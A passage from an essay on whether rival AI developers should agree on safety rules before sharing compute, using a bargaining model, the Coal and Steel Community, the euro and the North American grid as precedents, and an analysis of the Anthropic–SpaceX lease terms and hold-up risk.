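c ≤ q(G + s)

With G = 10 and s = 5, a conditional deal can win acceptance of a rule whose burden is at most 10. After integration, the limit is (G + s)q, or 15q. The two limits are equal when the probability q is G/(G + s), which is two thirds in this example.

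| Probability of expulsion, q | Costliest rule the member obeys after integration | Costliest rule it accepts as a condition of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 |

The first two rows support sharing first only if the member doesn't see the rule coming. A member that expected a rule costing 12 would not join a deal worth 10. Sharing first can therefore do better than a conditional deal only for rules that nobody expected, perhaps because a new danger appeared later.

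Integration also changes q, the probability that the others expel a rule-breaker. Whoever expels a member loses that member's fees or contribution to the joint work, and this loss grows with integration. Suppose that before integration s is zero and q is 0.8, so a member with a stake of 10 obeys rules costing it up to 8. Integration raises s to 5 and the stake to 15, but the others now hesitate and q falls to 0.5. The limit drops to 7.5, so the rules the partners can enforce become slightly weaker. In this example integration helps only if q falls by less than a third.

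SpaceX's position shows how much q could vary. An owner that draws a third of its revenue from one tenant will be reluctant to evict it unless others are waiting for the chips. The contract can also rule out the threat of eviction for a time. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic may give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so neither could use the 90-day exit to punish a broken rule before those dates.

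Integration can also raise c, the cost of a slowdown. A developer that has promised to pay for compute whether or not it uses it loses more from a rule that slows its growth. Suppose q is 0.5 and integration raises s from 0 to 5 and c from 6 to 9. The developer would break the rule in both cases, but its gain from doing so rises from 1 to 1.5.

The model makes the conditional deal look better than it is in one respect, because a member that accepts the rule at signing may later break it. If q is 0.5 and the rule's burden is 9, the member signs because 9 is less than 10. Once it has the compute, it breaks the rule because 9 is more than 7.5. In that case, putting rules first achieves no more than sharing compute first would have.

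One solution is for the member to perform before it receives the compute, for instance by installing the required security and admitting the evaluators. This works for measures that are hard to reverse, but not for a limit on training, which the member can abandon at any time. For continuing duties, the member can instead pledge something of value, which *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) compares to giving a hostage. If a neutral party holds a deposit of B and keeps it with probability p after a breach, the member complies when c is at most q(G + s) + pB. In the example the shortfall is 1.5, so a deposit of about 1.7 suffices if p is 0.9. The neutral party loses no fees by keeping the money, so p can be high even where q is low. The deposit still works only if someone detects the breach, which the design of sanctions must address.

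### What happened in 2026

The SpaceX leases came before the reported talks on a standards body, and Anthropic enlarged its leases while the talks continued.

| Date in 2026 | Compute | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic announces its lease of Colossus 1 | |
| 20 May | SpaceX discloses a fee of $1.25 billion a month and the extension to Colossus II | |
| 5 June | SpaceX discloses its lease to Google | |
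| 14 July | | Hassabis proposes a standards body |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for a slowdown and common standards |
| 15 September | | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google |
| 24 September | | The Information reports a plan to proceed without government oversight |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses SpaceX commitments of up to $120.5 billion | |

The talks began before they were announced. By 14 July Hassabis had discussed his idea with competing laboratories, the White House and European officials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also places the three companies' discussions before Amodei's essay. The first conversation could conceivably have come before the leases, but its date is not public.

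The companies in the leases and the talks only partly overlap, which suggests that the leases did not cause the talks. SpaceX is not reported to be in the talks, and OpenAI has no part in either lease. Anthropic and Google appear in both, but Google was not due to pay SpaceX the full rate until October, so in July it had little to lose by falling out with SpaceX.

The companies had also cooperated on safety well before SpaceX had any chips to rent out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry safety group in 2023, which they announced together in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. A supporter of sharing compute first could point out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google had invested in Anthropic, but those commercial ties do not explain why the two pairs joined each other.

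Politics and fear explain the timing better. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). After its own draft order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to 李. Altman similarly told OpenAI's staff that the body would have to form without relying on the US government to lead.

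The attack on Hugging Face made the talks more urgent in September but probably did not start them. Hassabis published on 14 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to the chronology in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Axios wrote that the administration had favoured light regulation until an earlier scare over Mythos, an Anthropic model. These events fit MIRI's account of rivals uniting against a threat better than Haas's account of spillover.

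The leases may have improved relations between Musk and Anthropic. Musk was hostile towards Anthropic in February but was praising it by early May, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). In September he endorsed Amodei's call and proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But his opinion had changed before the lease became public, so his meetings with Anthropic's staff may have built the trust that led to the lease. His motives are also unclear, because a slowdown could cost him rent but would give his own models time to catch up.

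Rivals with business ties do not always sign the same commitments either. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which includes some independent testing and a duty to shut down systems that go wrong. Google did not sign, although it supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This evidence shows only that the leases came before the talks, though they may have contributed to Musk's goodwill. The year's events do not test the view that common rules should come first, because the published lease terms that Cape Fear Advisors compared cover price, capacity and exit, and none makes compute conditional on a safety rule.

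### Which terms must come first

When q is below the break-even point, as it probably is between partners who depend on each other, the model sorts terms by their cost to a member. Terms that cost no more than q(G + s) can wait, because the member will obey them after integration anyway. Terms that cost more than this but less than G must come first, and the member must perform them or post collateral before it receives the compute. If a term costs more than G, access to compute is not enough to make a member accept it, and developers would need a law, a subsidy or a much greater fear of the consequences.

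Nobody will know these quantities exactly, but a designer can still ask whether a member would fight each term after integration and whether a breach would cause irreversible harm. If the answer to either question is yes, members should agree on that term before they share compute.

| Term | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the shared site | Before, with the defences in place | Nobody can take back a stolen model |
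| Access for outside evaluators | Before, with the evaluators at work | A member with something to hide will resist later |
| Limits on training, or a duty to pause | Before, with a deposit | The cost rises as members commit to more compute |
| A ban on using the lease to influence safety decisions | Before | The owner's power over the tenant grows after signing |
| Who may change the rules, and by what vote | Before | A dependent member may have to accept whatever its supplier wants |
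| Tests for particular dangerous abilities | After, by a procedure agreed before | The important tests will change with the models |
| Forms for reporting incidents, and auditors' qualifications | After | They cost little, and every member gains from a common format |

By this measure, leaving the planned Standards Authority until after the leases has done less harm than one might fear. Its proposed tasks include writing rules for incident reports and accrediting auditors, which could wait. It would also support outside testing before release and settle how developers carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which could be expensive for some members. 李's list of tasks does not include limits on the pace of development, the most expensive of Amodei's ideas.

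Developers that have already signed leases have another chance to add safety terms each time they sign an extension. Anthropic and SpaceX made or amended several agreements between May and October, and before each one either company could have refused to expand without a safety term. The next chance comes when the companies can give notice, which is after 31 December 2026 for Google and SpaceX, and from January and March 2027 for Anthropic and SpaceX. The three companies hope to launch the standards body at around the same time, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

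Anthropic would find it hard to threaten to leave at that point. Short-term compute is expensive, so Anthropic has good reason to replace it eventually. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027. If either party gave notice as soon as it could, the SpaceX capacity would be gone by the end of May, before most of that conditional capacity arrived.

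## What older joint institutions show about the order

Members of a joint institution rarely accept effective common powers after they have integrated, unless a crisis forces them to. Three older institutions illustrate this, although each followed a different order. The European Coal and Steel Community set up a common market and a governing authority together, but governments refused when the authority first asked to use its main emergency power. The euro area shared a currency for almost sixteen years before it had common banking supervision. North American electricity companies connected their networks decades before anyone could enforce reliability rules. These cases give some support for agreeing on burdensome rules before sharing compute, but none is a direct test of that order.

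### The Coal and Steel Community began with both

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. Coal and steel were scarce, and Germany's neighbours feared that it would use its dominance in both to hold back their reconstruction or to rearm. The six agreed on a common market without tariffs, quotas or subsidies. They opened it for coal, iron ore and scrap in February 1953 and for ordinary steel that May.

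A High Authority ran the market and had strong formal powers. Under the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, the Authority's nine members could not take instructions from any government or hold any interest in the coal and steel business. They made binding decisions by majority vote. They could tax production at up to 1 per cent of its value, borrow money and lend it to firms, and demand information. A firm that hid information or lied could be fined up to 1 per cent of its yearly turnover.

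*The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) describes how firms and governments ignored many of the Community's rules from the start. Firms had to publish their prices and keep to them, but in 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not. It then allowed them to depart from published prices by up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian steel producers sued, and the Community's court struck down the allowance. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only actor really held to the rules. Enforcement against governments was slow. Dutch coal producers challenged a German bonus for miners in 1956, the court ruled it illegal in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964.

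The serious test came in the late 1950s, when oil and cheap American coal displaced European coal and unsold stocks piled up at the mines. The High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it cap every firm's production and restrict imports. It needed the agreement of the Council, where each government had one minister, and the Council refused on 14 May 1959.

Each government had its own objection. Germany feared a move towards central planning, and France wanted different measures for different countries, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), a history from an archive at the University of Luxembourg. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal and that the French hinted they might disobey an order to cut output. The French minister said afterwards that most of his colleagues did not think the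 crisis was widespread and expected it to pass. An emergency power that requires members to agree there is an emergency can fail this way even if nobody acts in bad faith.

According to CVCE's history, all six governments opposed the plan. However, a report of the vote in the same archive (CVCE, 1997) lists Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as voting in favour, and Alter and Steinberg agree. Those three votes were not enough. A proposal needed either four of the six votes, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, or a tie in which two such countries supported it. Assuming that only Germany and France produced that much, together they could block anything that required the Council's agreement.

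In a shortage, by contrast, the treaty let the High Authority allocate scarce coal or steel if the Council could not agree unanimously on how to divide it. Because the drafters expected scarcity, disagreement among governments could block the Authority in a glut but not in a shortage. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they design a joint body while chips are scarce, giving it the power to ration compute but requiring everyone's consent for a pause in training.

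After the refusal, the High Authority turned to case-by-case aid, such as money for unemployed miners and permission for Belgian subsidies. Crisis quotas came only during a long steel slump that began in 1974. Governments first tried recommended prices and production limits that firms largely policed themselves, and some competitive firms delivered more steel than the limits allowed. The Council declared a manifest crisis in the early 1980s, and mandatory quotas then covered about 80 per cent of steel products, but governments kept rescuing their own firms.

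Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why the Council changed its mind. Governments now agreed that demand would not recover, and their own rescues had been expensive failures. They were also happy to let unelected officials take the blame for closing plants. The treaty was due to expire in 2002, so governments could grant a large power without worrying that it would grow forever. An expiry date might also make AI developers more willing to give a joint body emergency powers.

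The Community did better at reassuring its members than at regulating them. Alter and Steinberg consider it mainly a "paper tiger" as a regulator. Haas predicted that its success would win over firms and unions, but this did not happen. Alter and Steinberg do credit it with assuring Germany's neighbours that Germany would not dominate them again. They also suggest that the High Authority's readiness to back down may have made governments more comfortable with later integration. A weak safety body could build goodwill among AI developers in the same way, but it would not stop a member from training a dangerous model in the meantime.

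### The euro put the currency first

European governments had argued since the 1960s about whether their economies must become alike before they could share a currency. Germany and the Netherlands led the "economists", who wanted a long process of convergence first because they thought a common currency would break up if its members had different inflation rates and budget policies. France, Belgium and the European Commission led the "monetarists" (a label unrelated to Milton Friedman's school). They expected a shared currency to produce convergence, because a government that could no longer devalue would have to control wages and spending.

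Academic economists later refined both positions. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose argued in *The Endogeneity of the Optimum Currency Area Criteria* (1998) that countries trade more once they share a currency, and that more trade makes their business cycles more alike. Countries unfit for a common currency might therefore become fit for it after adopting it. Paul Krugman had argued the opposite in *Lessons of Massachusetts for EMU* (1993), saying that regions that trade freely tend to specialise, so a slump in one industry hits some of them much harder than others.

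The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 gave each camp something. Countries had to meet limits on inflation, deficits and debt before they joined, as the economists wished, but the treaty also set 1 January 1999 as the latest starting date. Monetary union began on that date, and Belgium and Italy joined with public debts of more than 100 per cent of national output, although the nominal limit was 60 per cent.

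The treaty left national governments to supervise banks and rescue them if they failed, even though banks could lend across borders throughout the single market. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016) explain in *Failing Forward* that when the American mortgage crisis hit European banks, some governments could not save their banks without risking their own insolvency. Money flowed from the weaker economies to the stronger ones, and those governments could not devalue their currency to reduce the damage.

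Governments repaired the system piece by piece. They created a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and agreed in 2012 on common supervision, which the European Central Bank began in November 2014. A main purpose of common supervision was to let the fund put money directly into troubled banks, but the fund never did.

Copelovitch, Frieden and Walter note that in 2016 economic activity in the euro area was still below its pre-crisis level, and that the global financial crisis and the euro crisis together did more lasting damage in Europe than the Great Depression. Common supervision from the start would probably have made the link between failing banks and failing governments less dangerous. It would not have prevented all of the damage, because part of it came from the United States and part from government debts, which supervisors do not control.

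Jones and colleagues call the pattern of repair "failing forward". Governments with different interests agree on the least that all of them can accept, which leaves gaps. The gaps contribute to a crisis, and governments respond with another minimal agreement that still transfers more power to common institutions. That agreement also has gaps, so the cycle can begin again. The monetarists were partly right. The currency did lead to common institutions, but through a crisis rather than the gradual convergence they had expected.

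In a later article, also called *Failing forward*, Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) explain when they expect this to happen. The crisis must be severe, which usually means that it affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the institution's survival. The common institutions should already have some power in the area, so that they can press for more. Going back must also do serious harm. Greece and Cyprus accepted harsh austerity rather than leave the euro, and sceptical governments chose not to risk pushing them out. In the bargaining model, members obeyed more burdensome rules when leaving would harm them more, and the prospect of that harm can also lead them to grant new powers.

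However, members sometimes have an easier way out of a crisis. Greece and Cyprus temporarily restricted movements of money, which eased the pressure without creating any new common power. Britain left the European Union altogether, but did itself serious harm. Jones and colleagues also discuss the attacks on courts and democracy in Hungary and Poland, where opponents of stronger action found ways to justify doing little. They stress that "forward" means only deeper integration, not necessarily improvement, and that repeated crises may erode public support. Compute leases that a developer can end on 90 days' notice are relatively easy to leave, so a crisis is less likely to push the parties into a stronger agreement.

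### The electricity grid connected first

Electricity companies connect their networks so that each can draw on its neighbours when it runs short of power, much as AI developers could with a mutual reserve of compute. These connections also let a failure spread from one network to another. In 1962 North American utilities set up an informal committee that wrote voluntary operating guides. A blackout across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada in 1965 led them to found the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, which later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

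The council could not punish anyone. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, write that it relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Each company wanted its neighbours to be reliable because their failures could spread to its own system. ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* says the system "worked reasonably well for 37 years", though New York City had a major blackout in 1977.

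The voluntary approach weakened in the 1990s, when the United States opened its electricity industry to competition and a company that spent money on reliability could lose business to one that did not. In December 1997 a panel the council had set up recommended mandatory standards, and a government task force reached a similar conclusion. The council reorganised and gave itself an independent board. By February 1999 it had agreed on the text of a proposed law with a broad coalition of industry groups. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed.

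On 14 August 2003 another blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which included NERC's proposed text almost unchanged. The act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national energy regulator, certify one organisation to write and enforce standards under its supervision. Within about eighteen months FERC had certified NERC and approved 83 mandatory standards.

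First and Faugust say the arrangement later adapted successfully, moving from rigid rules towards a focus on the most serious risks. They are lawyers at FERC, writing in a personal capacity, so they may see it more favourably than the companies that pay for it do. Their account of how it began is still useful. The law came only after a disaster, but eight years of preparation meant that Congress had a workable text within two years of it. AI developers who cannot yet agree on binding rules could still draft them, along with the legal changes those rules would need.

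The grid is the closest of the three cases to AI. Its members are mostly companies, and technical failures can spread from one to another. NERC's designers also borrowed heavily from US regulation of securities firms, as the planners of the Standards Authority have done with FINRA. But peer pressure among utilities had decades to take effect, and most utilities served separate territories. AI developers compete for the same customers from the start, so they resemble the utility industry after the 1990s, when its own experts had concluded that voluntary rules were no longer enough.

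### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

**Members that can disappear.** The other members of a European institution can expect to deal with France for decades, but an AI developer can change hands, as xAI did when SpaceX absorbed it, or go bankrupt. A buyer may care less about a safety agreement than the founder who signed it. In the grid's case, Enron was among the organisations that backed NERC's proposal in 1999, and it was bankrupt by the end of 2001. The proposal survived because many others supported it, whereas a safety body with three founders could not lose one so easily.

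Mines and power lines last for decades, but data-centre operators typically replace their hardware every three to four years, according to Futurium's *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, a proposal on a European Commission website, although older chips remain useful for running and adapting models. This affects the order of steps in two ways. Tenants have a chance to leave whenever they need new chips, so shared equipment ties partners together less tightly than a shared currency does. The older institutions also took far longer to gain effective powers than any generation of chips lasts.

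| Institution | Sharing began | Effective common power | Years between | Four-year chip generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | 1953 | Crisis quotas, early 1980s | About 28 | 7 |
| Euro | 1999 | Common banking supervision, 2014 | About 16 | 4 |
| Electricity grid | Before 1962 | Enforceable standards, 2007 | More than 45 | At least 11 |

For 28 years, the Coal and Steel Community had the formal power to impose quotas, but no firm had to obey one until governments consented. Long contracts slow turnover in AI somewhat. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to buy capacity from Amazon until 2036. Still, a joint safety body that took even sixteen years to gain effective powers would probably gain them too late.

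Europe could recover from the euro crisis, though it was terrible for many people, and North America could recover from the 2003 blackout. Failing forward, or learning from a failure and repairing the institution, is possible only if the harm stops and someone is left to make the repairs. A serious AI accident might not meet either condition.

A rough calculation shows how this changes the value of acting early. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart. If such a blackout happens every 38 years on average and costs $10 billion, a rule that prevents it is worth about $260 million a year. Members might reasonably reject a rule that costs more than that and wait for the next accident. If an equally likely accident would cost $1 trillion, a rule that prevents it would be worth about $26 billion a year.

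A second accident may also happen before members have finished responding to the first. If accidents happen independently, the chance is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the average number of accidents a year and t is the number of years the response takes. The first enforceable grid standards came about three and a half years after the 2003 blackout. If such blackouts happen once every 38 years on average, the chance of another during that time was about 9 per cent. If serious AI accidents were ten times as frequent, the chance over the same period would be about 60 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate for AI, but AI developers have reason to expect more accidents than grid operators do, because their products change every few months.

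### Which precedents AI authors prefer

Belfield takes his models for AI governance mainly from nuclear energy. He finds the comparison attractive because frontier training needs large, expensive and visible facilities and few companies make the equipment. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. In his scheme rules come first, since only those who accept oversight would get advanced chips. But he also expects the first modest structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. This is close to Haas's idea of spillover, and judging by the Coal and Steel Community, such pressure can be weak for decades.

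MIRI is more sceptical of analogies. It says a precedent shows only that people have managed a similar step before, while an analogy should also explain why an agreement would form and last. MIRI finds useful precedents in arms control but no satisfactory analogy. Nuclear non-proliferation agreements try to keep an existing technology out of the wrong hands, whereas MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe. MIRI prefers the comparison with wartime coalitions, but grants that the threat is not yet clear to everyone.

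MIRI cites the example of Bretton Woods, where the Allies planned the post-war financial system while they were still fighting the Second World War. Partners can therefore write lasting rules while a common fear still unites them, which may be easier than doing so afterwards. The developers planning the Standards Authority have such an opportunity now, because the attack on Hugging Face is recent.

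People can also borrow an institution's name without the features that made it work. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article on a science-policy news site, makes this complaint about European plans for a "CERN for AI". It attributes CERN's success partly to a treaty between governments, purely public funding and independence from industry. A standards body founded and funded by developers would lack all three. Comparing such a body to NERC would also be misleading if it had no government regulator behind it. NERC itself operated without one for decades, and during that time it could not make its members comply.

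The three institutions are better as precedents than as analogies, to use MIRI's distinction. They show that rivals can build a common authority and that legislators can give a voluntary body legal force, but not why companies that fear losing a race would agree to either.

### How much three cases can support

None of the three institutions put enforceable rules in place before its members began to share, so they can show how other orders turned out but not whether putting rules first would have gone better. Europe's nearest attempt at putting rules first failed at the outset in 1954, when France rejected treaties for a common defence and a political community. The treaties would have created common authorities in areas where governments guarded their independence closely. The economists' plan for the euro might have failed in the same way, leaving Europe without a common currency. Whether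 that would have been worse than the crisis depends on how much one values the currency.

Historians also write more about institutions that lasted. All three of these survived long enough for someone to repair them, which makes repair look more likely than it is. France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland agreed on common coins in 1865 through the Latin Monetary Union, but they never created a common central bank, and the union formally ended in 1927. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda set up a common market and joint authorities at the same time in the East African Community of 1967, which collapsed ten years later. A reader who knew only these two cases would conclude that failure does not lead members to repair their institutions.

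Even the pattern that the three survivors share may have little to do with order. If any large joint institution had a two-in-three chance of a serious crisis within fifty years, however it began, all three would have one about 30 per cent of the time by chance. The cases also differ in many other ways, such as whether a government stood behind the rules, how easily members could leave and what outside shocks hit them, and three cases are too few to separate so many possible causes.

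The record supports only a modest preference for agreeing in advance on any power that a joint body would need in an emergency, and for making sure that the members it would restrain cannot block its use. The evidence for this comes mainly from documents that show how the failures happened, such as the voting rule that stopped the High Authority in 1959 and the investigation that found violations behind the 2003 blackout, and less from counting cases. A study that followed joint institutions from their founding, including those that soon collapsed, would provide much better evidence about order than another study of only those that survived.

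## Writing a compute contract between rivals

A developer that rents chips from a rival needs enough notice to replace them, and someone other than the rival to judge whether it has broken a safety rule. The published terms of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX provide neither. They guarantee the capacity until spring 2027, after which SpaceX can take it back on 90 days' notice for any reason. Anthropic can leave on the same terms, and SpaceX earns a third or more of its revenue from Anthropic, so either company could pressure the other by threatening to end the agreements.

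### The agreements in June and October

The June terms come from SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic would use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus and the newer Colossus II. It would pay a lower rate during the build-up in May and June, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

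The first version of the prospectus, which Willison quoted in May, mentioned the 90 days but no initial period. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX had agreed to lease Colossus for 180 days, not for years. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back.

Anthropic's own prospectus of 26 October gives larger sums and later exit dates. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings:

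| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Notice period | 90 days, either side | 90 days, either side |

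Anthropic gave only the month in which each initial period ends, so the earliest exit is between the start of April and the start of May 2027 under one agreement, and between the end of May and the end of June under the other.

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November but kept these terms, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The next day, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, claiming that the lease would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite might well happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). On 18 November he told a conference that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, nearly six times what SpaceX had installed at the end of September. Anthropic had announced no such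 order, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). There are no reports that either company has given notice.

The full text of the agreements is not public. In late May staff at the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them, since a company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or its own models. It added that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. The short exit that SpaceX had requested therefore also helped it keep the contract private. Its case for not filing has weakened since June, because Anthropic's reported share of SpaceX's revenue rose from 19.5 per cent in the second quarter to 34.5 per cent in the third.

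Rivals can reasonably keep prices secret, but they have less reason to hide the exit and safety clauses, which regulators and a joint safety body would need to read.

### Musk's "harm humanity" condition

Soon after Anthropic announced the lease in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quoted both statements in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

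The condition does not appear in SpaceX's description of the agreements or in the terms that Infobae and Cape Fear Advisors reported from Anthropic's filing. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that it was also missing from the press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract contained it. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reported an alleged "Humanity Clause" but offered no evidence for it beyond the post. The contract could still contain the condition in an unpublished clause.

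Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can use the 90-day exit without giving a reason, so such a clause would matter mainly before then, or if it let SpaceX act without notice. During the initial periods, a power to cut off Anthropic's access for harming humanity would be dangerous for Anthropic because, as Willison remarked, Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Musk owns a direct competitor and was expected to hold about 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes after the share sale, so nobody inside the company could easily overrule him.

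In July, the week SpaceX released Grok 4.5, people on X speculated that SpaceX might end Anthropic's lease. Musk replied that he would never cut off Anthropic's access "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026). He cited his companies' record of helping competitors, for example by launching their satellites on fair terms.

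This assurance is more useful to Anthropic than silence, but it leaves open how much harm counts as "badly" and how long Musk will feel bound by it. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed in May, saw an 80 per cent chance that the deal would still exist in two years. His main doubt was that Musk might change his mind. If SpaceX means to keep the promise, it loses little by adding a minimum wind-down period to the contract.

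### How hold-up works

Hold-up depends on investments that lose value outside the relationship. Williamson distinguished several kinds, two of which fit compute well. A tenant's engineers learn the quirks of one site and adapt software to it, and an owner may build capacity only because it expects orders from a particular customer. Williamson also described how a party with many possible partners before signing has only one afterward. He argued that contracts cannot cover every future event and that some people will exploit the gaps.

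Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian showed how to measure the exposure in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the owner's costs, including the press. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can cut its offer to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to switch. The owner can therefore lose up to $2,000 a day, an amount Klein, Crawford and Alchian called an appropriable quasi-rent. An owner who foresees the problem may refuse to buy the press, insist on a long contract or merge with the customer.

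A long contract can itself create the hold-up problem. The best-known example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 General Motors promised to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher, which protected Fisher's investment in equipment. In the usual account, Fisher used this promise to overcharge when demand rose and refused to build plants near those of General Motors. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase disputed this history in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and found no such exploitation. The theory explains how hold-up can happen, but this case is weak evidence of how often it does.

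SpaceX's next-best customer may pay more than Anthropic does. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per GPU, while Google agreed to pay about $8,360. Part of the gap may reflect better chips, since Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, inferred from the payment schedule that SpaceX had not yet built Google's capacity when it signed. But if another customer would pay Google's price for Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs, SpaceX could earn almost $1.5 billion a month more by replacing Anthropic. Musk would probably notice the difference, because he has reportedly told his engineers that revenue per GPU matters more than benchmark scores, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026).

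SpaceX may already have used this advantage when the companies amended the agreements. The new fee of $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs at June's price per GPU, but about 371,000 at Google's price, which is not many more than Anthropic had before. The number of GPUs under the amended agreements doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic bought much more compute or mostly paid more per GPU.

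### What a sudden exit would cost

The loss from an eviction depends on the notice period and how long it takes to replace the GPUs. Suppose SpaceX gives three months' notice on 325,000 GPUs, and Anthropic starts looking for replacements that day but needs nine months to replace them all. If the replacements arrive evenly, a third are in place when the old GPUs go. The shortfall then shrinks steadily from two-thirds of the GPUs to zero over six months, averaging a third, so Anthropic loses 650,000 GPU-months. If all the replacements arrive at the end of month nine, Anthropic lacks 325,000 GPUs for six months and loses 1.95 million GPU-months.

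A developer may get T months' notice before losing N GPUs and need R months to replace them, where R is longer than T. It then loses N(R − T)²/(2R) GPU-months of computing if the replacements arrive evenly over the R months, or N(R − T) if they all arrive at the end.

| Replacement time | Loss with 3 months' notice, in GPU-months | Loss with 6 months' notice, in GPU-months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 244,000 to 975,000 | 0 |
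| 9 months | 650,000 to 1.95 million | 163,000 to 975,000 |
| 12 months | 1.10 million to 2.93 million | 488,000 to 1.95 million |

Nine months is an assumption, and replacement can be much faster when a supplier has spare chips. SpaceX was to hand over all of Colossus 1 within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and Google expected all its leased capacity about four months after SpaceX disclosed the lease. But Anthropic cannot count on another idle site of that size, and a developer that has to wait for a new building could need far longer than nine months.

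At the June price, the missing GPU-months would have cost between $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion to rent. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in about $2.07 for every dollar it spent on compute. If revenue fell in proportion to compute, Anthropic would lose between $5.2 billion and $15.5 billion in sales. After subtracting the rent it saved, it would be between $2.7 billion and $8 billion worse off. Those figures are also rough upper limits on the extra money that SpaceX could extract by threatening to give notice. Anthropic could reduce the loss by cutting training before service to customers, but its next model would then be late.

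Anthropic could make a similar threat. The same formula gives SpaceX's loss if N stands for the monthly fee and R for the time SpaceX needs to find new customers. With a monthly fee of $3.1 billion and six months needed to re-let the capacity, SpaceX would lose $2.3 billion if new customers arrived at a steady rate and $9.3 billion if they all came at the end. It would lose nothing if it re-let everything within the notice period, which it suggested to the regulator it could do.

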